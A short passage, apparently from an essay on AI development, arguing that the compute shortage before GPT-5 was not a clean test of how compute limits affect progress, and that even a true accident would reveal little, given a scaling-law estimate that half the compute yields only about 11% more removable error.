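The compute shortage before GPT-5 was not a clean test of this kind. Transformer reports that AI companies did not have enough compute to enlarge pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, while also running experiments and serving customers. GPT-5's success is some evidence that a developer can find another way to improve its models when compute is scarce. But OpenAI chose how to divide its compute, and would naturally have chosen the stage of training that it expected to help most.

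Researchers might learn little even from a true accident. Under the scaling law in the table, a developer with half its rival's compute would have a removable error only about 11% higher. Differences in data or team skill could easily hide an effect that small, so researchers would need many such accidents or a very large one.
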